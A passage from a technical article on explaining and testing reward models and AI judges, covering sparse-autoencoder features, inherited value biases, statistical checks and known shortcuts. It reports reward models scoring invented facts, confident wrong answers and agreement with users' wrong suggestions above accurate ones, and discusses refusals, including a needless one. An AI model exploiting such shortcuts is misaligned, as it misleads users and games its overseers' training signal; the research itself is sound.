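The design didn't make the model less accurate. A version with about 4 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model almost twice its size. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with random numbers and trained that layer along with the rest, the score was 68.4. These results show that an evaluator can use such features and still perform well, but they don't explain any existing evaluator.

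A feature's contribution to the score can be calculated exactly, but GPT-4o's description of the feature can be inaccurate. It described one feature with a negative weight as "derogatory, offensive, or illegal", but that feature was also active on a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. A feature for ethical considerations was active on "feel free to ask". Another feature, with a positive weight, covered calculations and programming. If two answers to a maths question activate it equally, it adds the same amount to both scores and can't explain why one scored higher. To explain a verdict, a developer needs to multiply each feature's weight by the difference in its strength between the two answers.

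### Features that distinguish safe responses

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, applied an autoencoder to reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 pairs, mostly concerned with safety. They looked for features that were more active in one side of the pairs than the other:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

In this formula, h_i⁺ is the total activity of feature i in the chosen responses, h_i⁻ is its total in the rejected ones, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. If h_i⁺ is 300, h_i⁻ is 100 and C is 100, the feature's value is 200/500, or 0.4. GPT-4o then read examples for the features with the largest positive or negative values and rated how relevant each feature was to safety.

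GPT-4o's ratings of safety relevance matched human ratings exactly for more than 80% of 500 random features. But a feature can be relevant to safety without representing safe content. The top feature had a value of 0.59, so it was more active in the chosen responses, which are generally the safe ones, yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. One likely reason is that refusals often name the harm they decline to assist with. The feature may represent a topic, and a reader who saw only its name would get the model's preference backwards.

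The values also don't take the reward head into account. They show which features differ between chosen and rejected responses, but the model might make little use of some of them. Retraining gives stronger evidence that the selected features track something real. Shi and colleagues used 32 safety features to find pairs in which the chosen response looked less safe than the rejected one, and removed the worst 4% of the data. A reward model trained on the rest scored 96.5 on a safety test, compared with 94.9 before any data was removed and 94.3 after removing 4% at random.

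The clearest reason to use an autoencoder is that it can reveal features a developer might miss when reading high-scoring responses and testing a few edits. Each feature still needs to be tested on real responses.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Another approach, which needs no autoencoder or labeller, is to have a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten reward models and the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma. Because the search covered every token, it was certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

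Two models from the same developer gave very different scores. The one based on Gemma put variations of "love" near the top, while the one based on Llama put "freedom" first. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model gave its lowest mainly to fragments of computer code, but it scored "homosexuals" second-lowest of all, below "jihadists".

Christian and colleagues suggest that such words score badly because they appear disproportionately in the rejected responses in safety data. If so, the models have learned a correlation that doesn't show whether annotators disliked the people named. This resembles the penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment.

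The wording of the question matters too. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, negative words scored higher, as they should. But the ranking did not fully reverse, and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive or negative each word was, this effect was significant in two of the ten models for "best" and eight for "worst". It may come from the original language models, which were trained to predict likely text.

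One-word answers are unusual, so a low score for a word doesn't prove that the model would give a low score to a full response containing it. The researchers found similar biases when they used an optimisation method to search for longer answers, but that search didn't cover every possible answer. A developer can test this more directly by rewriting responses so that they differ only in which group they mention, then comparing their scores.

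### Values inherited from the original language model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Llama and Gemma models differed, using 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". On positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on negative questions.

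The same difference appeared in the Llama and Gemma language models before anyone had turned them into reward models. To see which words separated the two most, the researchers compared the probabilities that each gave to every token as the answer:

$$\text{difference} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

Here p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.40, the result is 0.225 × 2.08, or about 0.47. The first factor keeps the value near zero for tokens that neither model is likely to use, even if one tiny probability is a thousand times the other. In the main comparison, "Freedom" had the highest value, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models.

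These are correlations across models that differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. With about 100,000 pairs from a second dataset, the gap mostly closed. But the same amount of data did not close the gap between either model and one based on Qwen, another family of language models.

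This is strong evidence that an explanation of the preference data can't fully explain the reward model trained on it. Inherited preferences could also explain why a reward model trained without any bold type still slightly favoured it. Nobody has traced that preference to its source, but a developer could test whether it was inherited by training a different language model on the same data and checking whether the preference disappears.

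### Did the stated reason decide the verdict?

An AI judge can offer an explanation without any of this work. Asked to compare the two kettle responses, it might choose A and write that A "gives exact proportions". If the judge wrote its verdict first, the stated reason can't have influenced it. If it wrote the reason first, the reason may have influenced the verdict, or the judge may have been going to choose A anyway and produced a reason to fit. Common training methods don't prevent this because they check only the verdict.

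To test the judge's stated reason, the developer can remove the proportions from A, leave everything else alone and ask for several new verdicts. If A wins just as often, the proportions probably weren't decisive. The developer should also change things the judge didn't mention, such as the formatting or the order of the responses. If turning A's bullets into prose makes B win, formatting mattered. If the judge picks whichever response comes first and praises its content each time, its stated reasons omit the effect of order.

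When the judge writes its critique before its verdict, the developer can also test whether the verdict follows the critique. The developer edits the critique to say that B gives exact proportions, leaves both responses unchanged, and checks whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the critique had little influence. If it does, the critique matters, but the developer still doesn't know what led the judge to write the original one.

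A judge's stated reasons can also mention a fault that doesn't affect its verdict, as happened with one model in Kaliutau's tests of rewritten passages.

### Extracting general rules from a judge

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasons often sound persuasive without being causally connected to the decision. They therefore check proposed reasons against a judge's behaviour and combine them into general rules. They study two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, that label text as harmful or harmless without giving reasons.

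For each text, a separate language model first proposes reasons for both possible verdicts. LIME then finds the words that influenced the judge, and another model keeps only the reasons that these words support. When a user asked how to cut off the heads of fish they were cooking, the judge wrongly labelled the question harmful. The explanation attributed this verdict to "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". The reasons after "despite" suggest how to correct the judge's instructions.

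The method then groups similar reasons and gives each group a broader name, and another program checks that the name follows from the reasons it replaces. The final rules have the form "harmful if the text contains this, despite that". For Granite Guardian, the rules matched between 71% and 98% of the judge's verdicts across seven datasets. They did better than a method based on single words on six datasets and equally well on the seventh. For LlamaGuard, the word-based method matched more verdicts than the rules on five of the seven.

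High agreement is easy to reach on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. They consist of harmful requests, so a rule that labels everything harmful would probably match most of a good judge's verdicts. XSTest is harder because it includes safe questions that sound dangerous. On that dataset, the rules matched 74% of Granite Guardian's verdicts and 60% of LlamaGuard's.

Another result is evidence against the rules as an explanation, although Gajcin and colleagues present it as a strength. On one dataset, adding unrelated text before and after each passage lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of the rules rose by 4. The rules therefore don't describe how this judge responds to irrelevant text, though they may be the better classifier. The method also uses LIME to test the words and a language model to decide whether they support a proposed reason, but it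 never removes that reason from the text to see whether the verdict changes.

The researchers also tested whether the rules help people predict a judge's verdicts. Eighteen colleagues saw either these rules or the word-based ones and guessed the judge's verdict on ten prompts. Those who saw the new rules were right 60% of the time and the others 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet those who saw the new rules rated them as more useful, which suggests that asking people how useful they find an explanation is a poor substitute for testing it.

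### Using a judge's reasons as hypotheses

A judge's written reasons are easy to collect, already in words and specific to the responses being compared. They can also include details that embeddings tend to miss, such as a wrong ratio of vinegar to water. They are therefore a good source of candidate attributes, especially for factual mistakes and unusual prompts.

A judge's stated reasons are poor evidence of how much an attribute matters. If "clearer" appears in 70% of a judge's critiques, the judge may reward clarity, or it may use the word for any response it has chosen. To find out, a developer can group the reasons from a large set of verdicts into attributes and have a different model label the responses for each attribute without seeing the verdicts. The developer can then test the strongest candidates by rewriting responses to change the attribute and checking whether the verdicts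 change. Attributes that the judge rarely mentions, such as length and position, should go through the same tests.

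## Checking an explanation before relying on it

An attribute can look convincing and still be wrong, whether it came from a regression, an autoencoder or a judge's written reasons. The easiest check is to ask people whether the explanation makes sense. A stronger test is to use it to predict verdicts on new pairs, which is harder to do by luck. Stronger again is to change responses to new prompts and see whether the verdicts change as the explanation predicts. These checks catch different errors, so a developer has to decide which errors matter.

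### Whether an explanation makes sense to people

The reasons that some Community Alignment annotators wrote down offer one such check, because Movva and colleagues had not used them to learn their features. Across 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the reasons matched a feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. If a reason with no real match still has a 33.3% chance of matching by accident, about 41% of the reasons had a real one:

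$$0.406 + 0.594 \times 0.333 = 0.604$$

This makes it likely that the features are related to what annotators noticed, but it doesn't show that the features influenced their judgments. Many of the annotators' stated reasons are short, and people often describe their own reasoning badly. An annotator swayed by headings and bullets may write only that the answer was clear.

Movva and colleagues also asked three outside machine-learning researchers to rate 47 features that predicted the verdicts. The raters answered two yes/no questions about each feature: whether it helped them understand what people prefer, and whether its meaning was clear. By majority, they found 41 of the 47 helpful and all 47 clear. Movva and colleagues call this a "sniff test". It mainly shows that the descriptions are readable, because the raters saw only features that predicted the verdicts, and a sensible description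 of a preference that nobody has might have earned the same ratings. Mixing in attributes that had no effect, or reversing the direction of some real effects, would have made the test more demanding.

Sounding reasonable is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because people and language models can find a reason for almost any preference. In tests of *RewardExplainer* on the reward model FsfairX, a language model rated the quality of the best explainer's suggestions at 1.65 out of 2, yet fewer than half of them passed both rewriting tests. A developer who trusts plausibility will also discard true findings that sound odd, such as a leading reward model favouring three spaces between words.

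### Predicting verdicts on new pairs

An explanation that only describes the pairs it came from will predict badly on others. Researchers often measure such predictions with AUC, short for "area under the curve". If we pick at random one pair that response A won and one that response B won, AUC is the probability that A's predicted chance of winning was higher in the pair it won. Suppose A won three pairs, where its predicted chances were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and lost two, where they were 0.5 and 0.3. Of the six ways to match a win with a loss, only 0.4 against 0.5 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

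On this measure, Movva and colleagues' features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Much of the shortfall from 1 is probably noise, since annotators disagree with each other and with themselves. A larger reward model hardly helped. On Community Alignment, a model with 3 billion parameters predicted 68.6% of verdicts correctly, and one with 8 billion predicted 68.7%.

The gap between 0.672 and 0.766 has other possible causes:

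- **Missing attributes.** The features keep 84% of the improvement over guessing that the full embeddings provide, but only 67% of the reward model's. So more of the loss comes from what the embeddings leave out than from reducing them to 32 features.
- **Noisy measurements.** A feature can stand for a real attribute but measure it roughly, which weakens its predictions.
- **Interactions.** The regression adds up separate effects, so a single weight for lists will be wrong if their effect depends on the kind of prompt.

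A developer can check for interactions among the attributes by fitting boosted trees to the same labels. If the trees predict much better than the regression, interactions matter. If the trees do no better but a reward model does, the labels are probably incomplete or too rough. It also helps to report how well word count alone predicts the verdicts, because an AUC of 0.67 for the regression would be unimpressive if word count reached 0.66.

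In another version of this test, a reader sees the explanation and predicts what the evaluator will do next. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls this simulatability and uses a language model as the reader. As with an AI judge given a list of principles, the reader should also predict without the explanation, for comparison.

### Why good predictions don't show cause

Testing on held-out data protects against chance patterns, but not against real correlations with the wrong attribute. If an evaluator rewards only detail, and detailed answers usually contain lists, lists will still predict its verdicts in new pairs from the same source.

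*RewardExplainer* compared two methods of producing attributes using both prediction and rewriting tests, and a developer who looked only at prediction would have judged the methods equal. On FsfairX, a language model that read one attribute picked the higher-scoring response about equally often whether the attribute came from GPT-4o (74.6%) or from contrastive explanations (74.5%). But 36% of GPT-4o's attributes passed both rewriting tests, compared with 21% of those from contrastive explanations. Some of that gap may come from attributes that were too broad to edit.

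*UNMASK* tests whether classifiers, which assign texts to categories, rely on the patterns that predict the correct category. One task is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers found ten surface patterns that predicted the correct category, such as a negative word in the second sentence, and confirmed each on held-out data. They then edited the patterns out without changing the correct category. The model BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of one category by ten, but neither model relied on it.

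On film reviews, the same procedure found words that predicted whether a review was positive. The researchers could test five of these words in one dataset and eight in another, and removing them had no significant effect on BERT's predictions in any of the 13 cases. This shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words. It may still use such words, because the edits had to keep each review's sentiment and so left other evidence of it.

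Benchmarks for evaluators have the same problem. *UNMASK* searched the safety questions in RewardBench 2 and found that apologetic refusals, wherever they occurred, perfectly predicted the benchmark's verdict. The verdicts of any evaluator that does well on those questions will therefore correlate with apologies, even if adding an apology to a response would not change the score the evaluator gives it.

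### Planting a preference

None of these checks shows what a method has missed. To measure that, researchers can give an evaluator a preference they have chosen and see whether the method finds it.

Wang and colleagues tested the first step of their search by planting rewards for headings, lists and an opening word such as "Sure". The proposer often suggested the opening word despite heavy noise, but it found planted attributes less often when nearly all or nearly none of the responses had them. The success rates are rough because each condition had only ten trials. Seven successes out of ten, for instance, are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%.

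The test makes it less likely that the search overlooks a common, visible preference. But it covers only the proposal step, and researchers have long suspected all three attributes, so a language model might suggest them whatever the scores were. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) found a similar problem when a language model studied patterns of English usage. A model could produce most of the hypotheses without seeing the texts, though it needed the texts to measure the patterns. The paper suggests planting patterns that are known not to exist and comparing several models.

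For a reward model, a developer could plant a reward for mentioning a day of the week, which a proposer is unlikely to guess. Running the same test without the planted reward is also worthwhile. If the proposer suggests opening words in seven of ten runs with the planted reward and six of ten without it, the planted reward made little difference.

Planted preferences also make scoring harder, because the evaluator has other preferences that a method may correctly find. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for systems that propose hypotheses from data, uses two scores. Precision is the share of distinct proposals that an intervention supports, whether or not they were planted. Recall is the share of planted patterns that the system finds. Suppose a developer plants five preferences and a method proposes eight attributes. Rewriting tests support six of them, four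 of which match planted preferences. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 4/5, or 80%. The two supported proposals that weren't planted are genuine findings, so they aren't counted as errors.

### Running the method where there is nothing to find

The opposite test is to run the whole method on data that contains no preference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, and some seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

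The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, which can't have learned anything about sentiment. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations still correlated with sentiment, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss with statistics alone, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. The researchers therefore recommend comparing results with those from a randomized network as well as with chance. Their advice applies to autoencoders too, because other researchers have found features that look meaningful in networks with random weights.

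With preference data, a developer can randomly reassign the winner in each pair and repeat every step, from proposing attributes to fitting the regression. Any attribute that passes is a false positive, because the winners are now random. If the real verdicts yield 12 attributes and the shuffled ones yield four, perhaps a third of the 12 are also false positives. Shuffling won't detect a labeller that attributes good qualities to whichever response it prefers, because shuffling also removes the correlation between the labeller's preference and the verdict.

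### Correcting for the number of attributes

If 50 attributes have no effect and a developer tests each at the usual 5% level, two or three will appear significant on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 92%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the attribute has no effect. With 50 tests, an attribute needs an original p-value below 0.001 to remain significant at the 5% level.

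This correction makes even one false result unlikely, but it can discard many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false results among those that pass. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha$$

where i is the position in the list and α is the acceptable share, often 5%. That attribute and all those before it pass. Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.018, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so all four pass. Under Bonferroni, only the first would. The looser procedure suits a list of candidates for further testing, and the stricter one suits a short list of final claims.

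*UNMASK* applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to one part of the data, then requires each pattern to pass again on the rest. When it searched the RewardBench 2 questions about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed both checks. Those questions may have no surface pattern, or they may have one that its short programs can't express.

With either correction, the developer has to count every attribute they tried, including those they dropped. Both corrections account only for chance, not for a labeller's systematic errors.

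### Fresh prompts and other rewriters

After a long search, the surviving attributes are partly the lucky ones, so their measured effects will tend to be too large. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their 17 final candidates on prompts that they had not used before. Three rewriters each produced their own edits, and an attribute had to show an effect with at least two of them. To check this, the researchers took the second-smallest of the three p-values, doubled it, multiplied it by 17 and required the result to be below 0.01. For p-values of 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.4, the calculation is

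$$0.0002 \times 2 \times 17 = 0.0068$$

so the attribute passes, even though one rewriter found nothing.

Ten of the 17 attributes passed for both the reward model and the judge, three only for the reward model, two only for the judge, and two for neither. For the three that passed only for the reward model, its preference seems real, but the judge did not clearly disfavor them. The test is strict, so failing it doesn't prove that an attribute has no effect.

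The choice of rewriter made a large difference. Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5 mini during the search to save money. In the final test, GPT-5 mini produced the largest effect on the reward for 12 of the 17 attributes, compared with about six expected by chance. The search may have selected attributes that suited the way GPT-5 mini edits, or GPT-5 mini may make stronger edits. The most extreme case was long bullets with several sentences, which raised the reward by 6.4 points with GPT-5 mini but by only 0.3 and 1.0 with the other two rewriters. Three of the ten attributes that passed had no clear effect on the reward with one of the rewriters.

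The researchers changed the responses and the scores moved, which is much stronger evidence than a prediction. But the new prompts came from the same topics as the old ones. When Wang and colleagues put three spaces between words in responses on all 20 topics, the average change in reward ranged from +2.4 points on conspiracy theories to −3.7 on workplace emails. The claim that this reward model gives higher scores to extra spaces would therefore be false for a developer whose users mostly ask for help with email.

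Labels need the same kind of repetition, with a second labeller.

### When two explanations both pass

Two explanations can both pass every test so far. For example, one might be that the evaluator rewards bullets, and the other that it rewards putting each step on its own line. These features nearly always occur together in ordinary responses, and a rewriter that removes the bullets will usually join the lines as well, so more pairs of the same kind won't show which feature the evaluator rewards.

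*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a deeper problem than chance results, because no correction or larger sample can solve it. The developer instead needs a case in which the explanations predict different scores, such as the same steps written on separate lines without bullets. If the score stays as high as it was with bullets, the line breaks were enough. If it falls to the level of ordinary prose, the bullets mattered. If it lands in between, both probably contribute.

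### How much evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Responses with this attribute win more often in this dataset | Labels checked by people, and an effect on held-out pairs after correcting for every attribute tried |
| These attributes account for most of the predictable part of the verdicts | Held-out predictions compared with those of a trained reward model and of length alone |
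| This attribute changes the evaluator's score | Rewrites of responses to fresh prompts by at least two rewriters, compared with edits that leave the attribute alone |
| This attribute decided this verdict | Edits to these two responses that reverse the verdict when similar edits to other attributes don't |
| The evaluator has this preference in general | The same rewriting test on several topics and on real users' prompts |
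| The search has found the evaluator's main preferences | High recall of planted preferences that are as rare and as weak as the ones that would matter |

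## Telling shortcuts from substantive criteria

Rewriting tests can show that an attribute raises an evaluator's score, but not whether it should. The attribute is a shortcut if it raises the score without making the response better for its purpose. It is a substantive criterion if people would, on reflection, want the evaluator to reward it. The same attribute can be either, depending on the prompt. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points to any answer that warns against mixing vinegar with bleach. The warning belongs in an answer about descaling a kettle, but it is padding in a recipe for salad dressing. Both answers gain the same 0.5 points, so the scores alone can't show that only the first deserves them.

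An attribute's correlation with the right answer doesn't show whether it is a shortcut or a substantive criterion. The words that *UNMASK* found in film reviews, such as "terrible", predict a negative review because reviewers use them to say that a film is bad. In the paper's task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the number of words the sentences share also predicts the answer, although sharing words has no logical bearing on it. Both patterns passed the same statistical tests, so telling them apart requires knowing what the task asks for.

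### What each test can show

One common test is whether a stronger judge penalizes what the reward model rewards. Wang and colleagues use this test in their search, and they expect the choice of judge to matter little, provided that the judge is capable and broadly aligned with human values.

The main weakness of this test is that the judge has its own biases. Suppose a change makes an answer 1 point worse for the reader, but the judge's bias adds 2 points to the answer's score. The judge then prefers the worse answer, and the test misses a shortcut. If another change makes an answer 0.5 points better but the judge's bias subtracts 1 point, the test reports a shortcut that isn't there. Such differences are common enough to matter. In the studies described earlier, judges favoured extra files more than people did, and they agreed with people on legal advice only about 30% of the time.

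Besides using the judge, Wang and colleagues read the surviving candidates before the final test and kept only those they considered undesirable to people. One they kept was a "Notes" section in the documentation of sample code, listing the code's assumptions and the unusual inputs it handles. The reward model favoured it, but the judge did not. Someone who wants a two-line fix may find such notes a nuisance, but a team maintaining the code for years would probably want them.

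A developer can also compare the evaluator with human choices. These are more direct evidence of what readers want, but people reward shortcuts too, and they can't penalise a fault they don't notice. Wang and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made answers more convincing without making them more accurate. A model can also learn something from human choices that the annotators didn't intend. In HH-RLHF, the predicted win rate was 7 points higher for responses that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question, and 14 points lower for responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected. The annotators may have wanted help where help was possible, but Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices may instead learn to avoid any sign of uncertainty.

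The remaining test is to add the attribute while keeping the content fixed. If the score still rises, better content can't be the reason. This works best for attributes that carry no information. It is less conclusive for a list, because putting each step on its own line may make the steps easier to follow. The test then shows that the evaluator rewards the format, but the developer still has to find out whether the format helps. The test can't be used for attributes such as accuracy, because changing them means changing the content.

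### Extra spaces and invented facts

All the available evidence suggests that the Skywork model's preference for three spaces between words is a shortcut. Wang and colleagues' search arrived at this preference from a single typing error. Adding the spaces doesn't change any words, so it can't improve the content. The judge almost never preferred the spaced version, and it is hard to think of a reader who would benefit from it.

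Even a clear shortcut may not be urgent to fix. Chatbots hardly ever put three spaces between words, so a chatbot in training may never produce the pattern and be rewarded for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the same may be true of several of their findings.

Invented facts are more worrying, because chatbots produce them readily. The search found this problem on questions about events that sound plausible but never happened. In one example, a user asked whether a newspaper had corrected an election poll on its website but not in print. The original response said it couldn't provide information about specific articles. The rewriter added a denial from an editor-in-chief called Jane Doe.

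Wang and colleagues ran a follow-up test covering any specific invented detail that was not obviously wrong. They told the rewriter to keep the length and tone, and not to turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse. The invented details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, with a margin of error of about 0.5, but their win rate with the judge was 16%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 points predicts that annotators would choose the version with invented details 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards like this may be one reason chatbots become more convincing during training.

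Even here, whether invention counts as a shortcut depends on the user's purpose. These users wanted to know whether something had happened, so made-up evidence harms them. If a user asks for a short story about a newspaper, inventing an editor is appropriate. The reference judge can also make the same mistake as the reward model: if it can't tell that a detail is false, it may reward the detail for being specific.

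### Sustainability: irrelevant or unwelcome?

The penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment is harder to classify. It lowers the predicted win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues attribute it to irrelevance, and some of their examples support this. In one, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the annotator chose a different response over one that recommended renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons.

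A different example is less clear. The prompt asked what was driving the growth of remote work. The rejected response cited environmental concerns and the emissions saved by not commuting, while the chosen one cited wellbeing and work–life balance. Environmental concern does answer the question, even if it is not one of the main causes.

The size of the penalty also varied with the annotators' politics and country, which suggests that irrelevance may not fully explain it. If individual preferences vary around the average as Movva and colleagues assume, their estimates imply that about 10% of annotators favoured mentions of sustainability. Values and relevance may well interact, since people who care less about the environment may be less tolerant of irrelevant mentions of it.

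A developer can test a reward model by scoring responses with and without sustainability advice on two sets of prompts, one where the topic is out of place and one where the user asks about it, for example how to cut a household's emissions. This doesn't require knowing why the annotators made the choices the model was trained on. If the penalty for the advice disappears on the second set, the model has learned something close to relevance. If the penalty remains, the model has learned a shortcut in which leaving out the topic raises the score.

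### Refusals: a dispute about values

On LMArena, refusing a request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found there. They consider many of the votes against refusals unsafe. In one pair, a model declined to write a script that dwelt on the body of an underage character, and the voter chose the model that wrote it. Most developers would say the refusal was right.

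Other refusals are more debatable. One visitor asked for a darkly comic interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who seems to have eaten the others. One model refused because the story implied harmful acts, although many publishers would print such a story. The voter again preferred the model that complied. This vote and the previous one count in the same way toward the 31-point figure.

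Dislike of refusals doesn't explain all of the disagreement over safety. Responses that avoided sexual content also did 14 points worse, and the effect was unchanged when Movva and colleagues removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal. Companies would differ on whether their chatbot should satisfy adult users' preference for responses that don't avoid sexual content.

On safety questions, the benchmark RewardBench 2 often counts a refusal as correct where LMArena's voters would prefer an answer. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes, and it picked the correct response to only 8.9% of these questions, where random guessing would get 25%. The model had learned the voters' preference, which the benchmark counts as an error. Collecting more votes would only measure that preference more precisely. The developer has to decide which requests the chatbot should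 refuse, and then check whether the evaluator favours refusals for those requests and helpful answers for the rest. An evaluator that favours refusals for every request, or for none, is judging the refusal without regard to the request.

### How far the known shortcuts persist

Researchers have known about several shortcuts for years, and developers have tried to remove them. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models to see which ones remained. Three of the models are from the Skywork family, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and one is an older model built on DeBERTa.

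Its test of length used school maths problems. For each problem, the researchers took a wrong solution (184 words on average) and a correct one of similar length (171 words on average). They then had a language model pad the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Correct solution as written | Correct solution padded |
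|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the lengths were similar, so its success with padded solutions came from rewarding length. The four newer models have the opposite bias, against long answers. Their developers selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the researchers think this went too far. The language model that did the padding may also have introduced confusing steps, which would explain part of the drop.

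This test is fairer than requiring that length never matter. A reader may reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct solutions, but nobody wants a wrong solution because it is brief. The test also shows that a simple correlation can wrongly suggest a preference for long answers. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised padding when correctness was held fixed, even though its rewards had a correlation of 0.27 with length across RewardBench 2.

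Expressions of doubt also had a large effect. An evaluator that can identify the correct answer should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hesitant correct answer, then a hesitant wrong one, and a confident wrong answer last. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice maths, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hesitant wrong answer above a confident wrong one in only 0.7% of cases. Confidence is desirable in a correct answer, so the shortcut is rewarding it whether or not the answer is correct.

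The same applies to agreeing with the user. The models that often favoured a user's wrong suggestion also favoured correct ones 60 to 99.6% of the time. The Allen Institute's model had the highest rate for correct suggestions, but it also favoured wrong ones 58% of the time. A developer who measured only how much the model rewards agreement would not distinguish agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with wrong ones.

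Order is a simpler case because no reader benefits when an evaluator responds to it. A reward model can't favour whichever response comes first, but it can be affected by the order of possible answers listed in a question. On school maths, Skywork-Llama-8B was 24 percentage points more accurate when the question listed the correct answer first rather than last. On the BigBench benchmark, the order made no difference to this model.

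The evidence on writing style is weaker. The researchers measured how typical each response was of a particular language model's writing, compared with nine other models. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Across all ten language models, the average absolute correlation was only about 0.1. The comparison did not control for content, so responses typical of that Qwen model may have been better.

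Reward models' preference for bold type has lasted. The 2025 version of *From Lists to Emojis* reported that one reward model strongly favoured bold type and disfavoured exclamation marks and emojis, and Wang and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern in the newer Skywork model.

Replacing a reward model with an AI judge doesn't avoid these problems, since judges have biases too, such as favouring an answer for its position or because they wrote it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses one benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, to test seven general-purpose language models prompted as judges, four models trained for judging, and a set of reward models. This comparison helps in choosing a reference judge, because a judge can't reveal a bias that it shares with the reward model.

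### Shortcuts in the test data

Benchmarks can also contain shortcuts, which may let an evaluator score well for the wrong reasons. *UNMASK* searched RewardBench 2 for surface patterns that predict which response counts as correct. On most questions, a response picked at random has a 75% chance of being wrong.

| Type of question | Pattern in the response | How often such responses were correct or wrong |
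|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | More than 300 words | Wrong 82% of the time |
| Focus | Contains "In summary," | Wrong 92% of the time |
| Safety | Contains an apology | Correct 89% of the time |
| Maths | Offers to help solve the problem "step by step" | Correct 86% of the time |
| Factuality | Has section headings | Correct 47% of the time |

The figure for responses of more than 300 words is close to the 75% expected by chance because most of the Focus responses were that long. But the reported odds ratio of 6.39 implies that responses of 300 words or fewer were correct nearly 60% of the time. An evaluator could therefore do well on these questions by choosing a short response, without considering whether it stays on topic.

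A shortcut can closely accompany a substantive criterion, as apologies do with refusals. The right response to a safety question is often to refuse, and chatbots tend to apologise when they refuse. To separate the two, a developer can add an apology to a harmful answer and remove the apology from a refusal. Neither edit should change which response scores higher.

*UNMASK* did not run any reward model on these patterns, so the table shows which ones an evaluator could exploit, not whether existing evaluators do. When *One Bias After Another* removed the direction for length, the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Little of their accuracy, apparently, depends on a simple preference about length. The benchmark is still a poor place to look for a bias against long answers, because that bias would help on the Focus questions.

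### When length and structure help the reader

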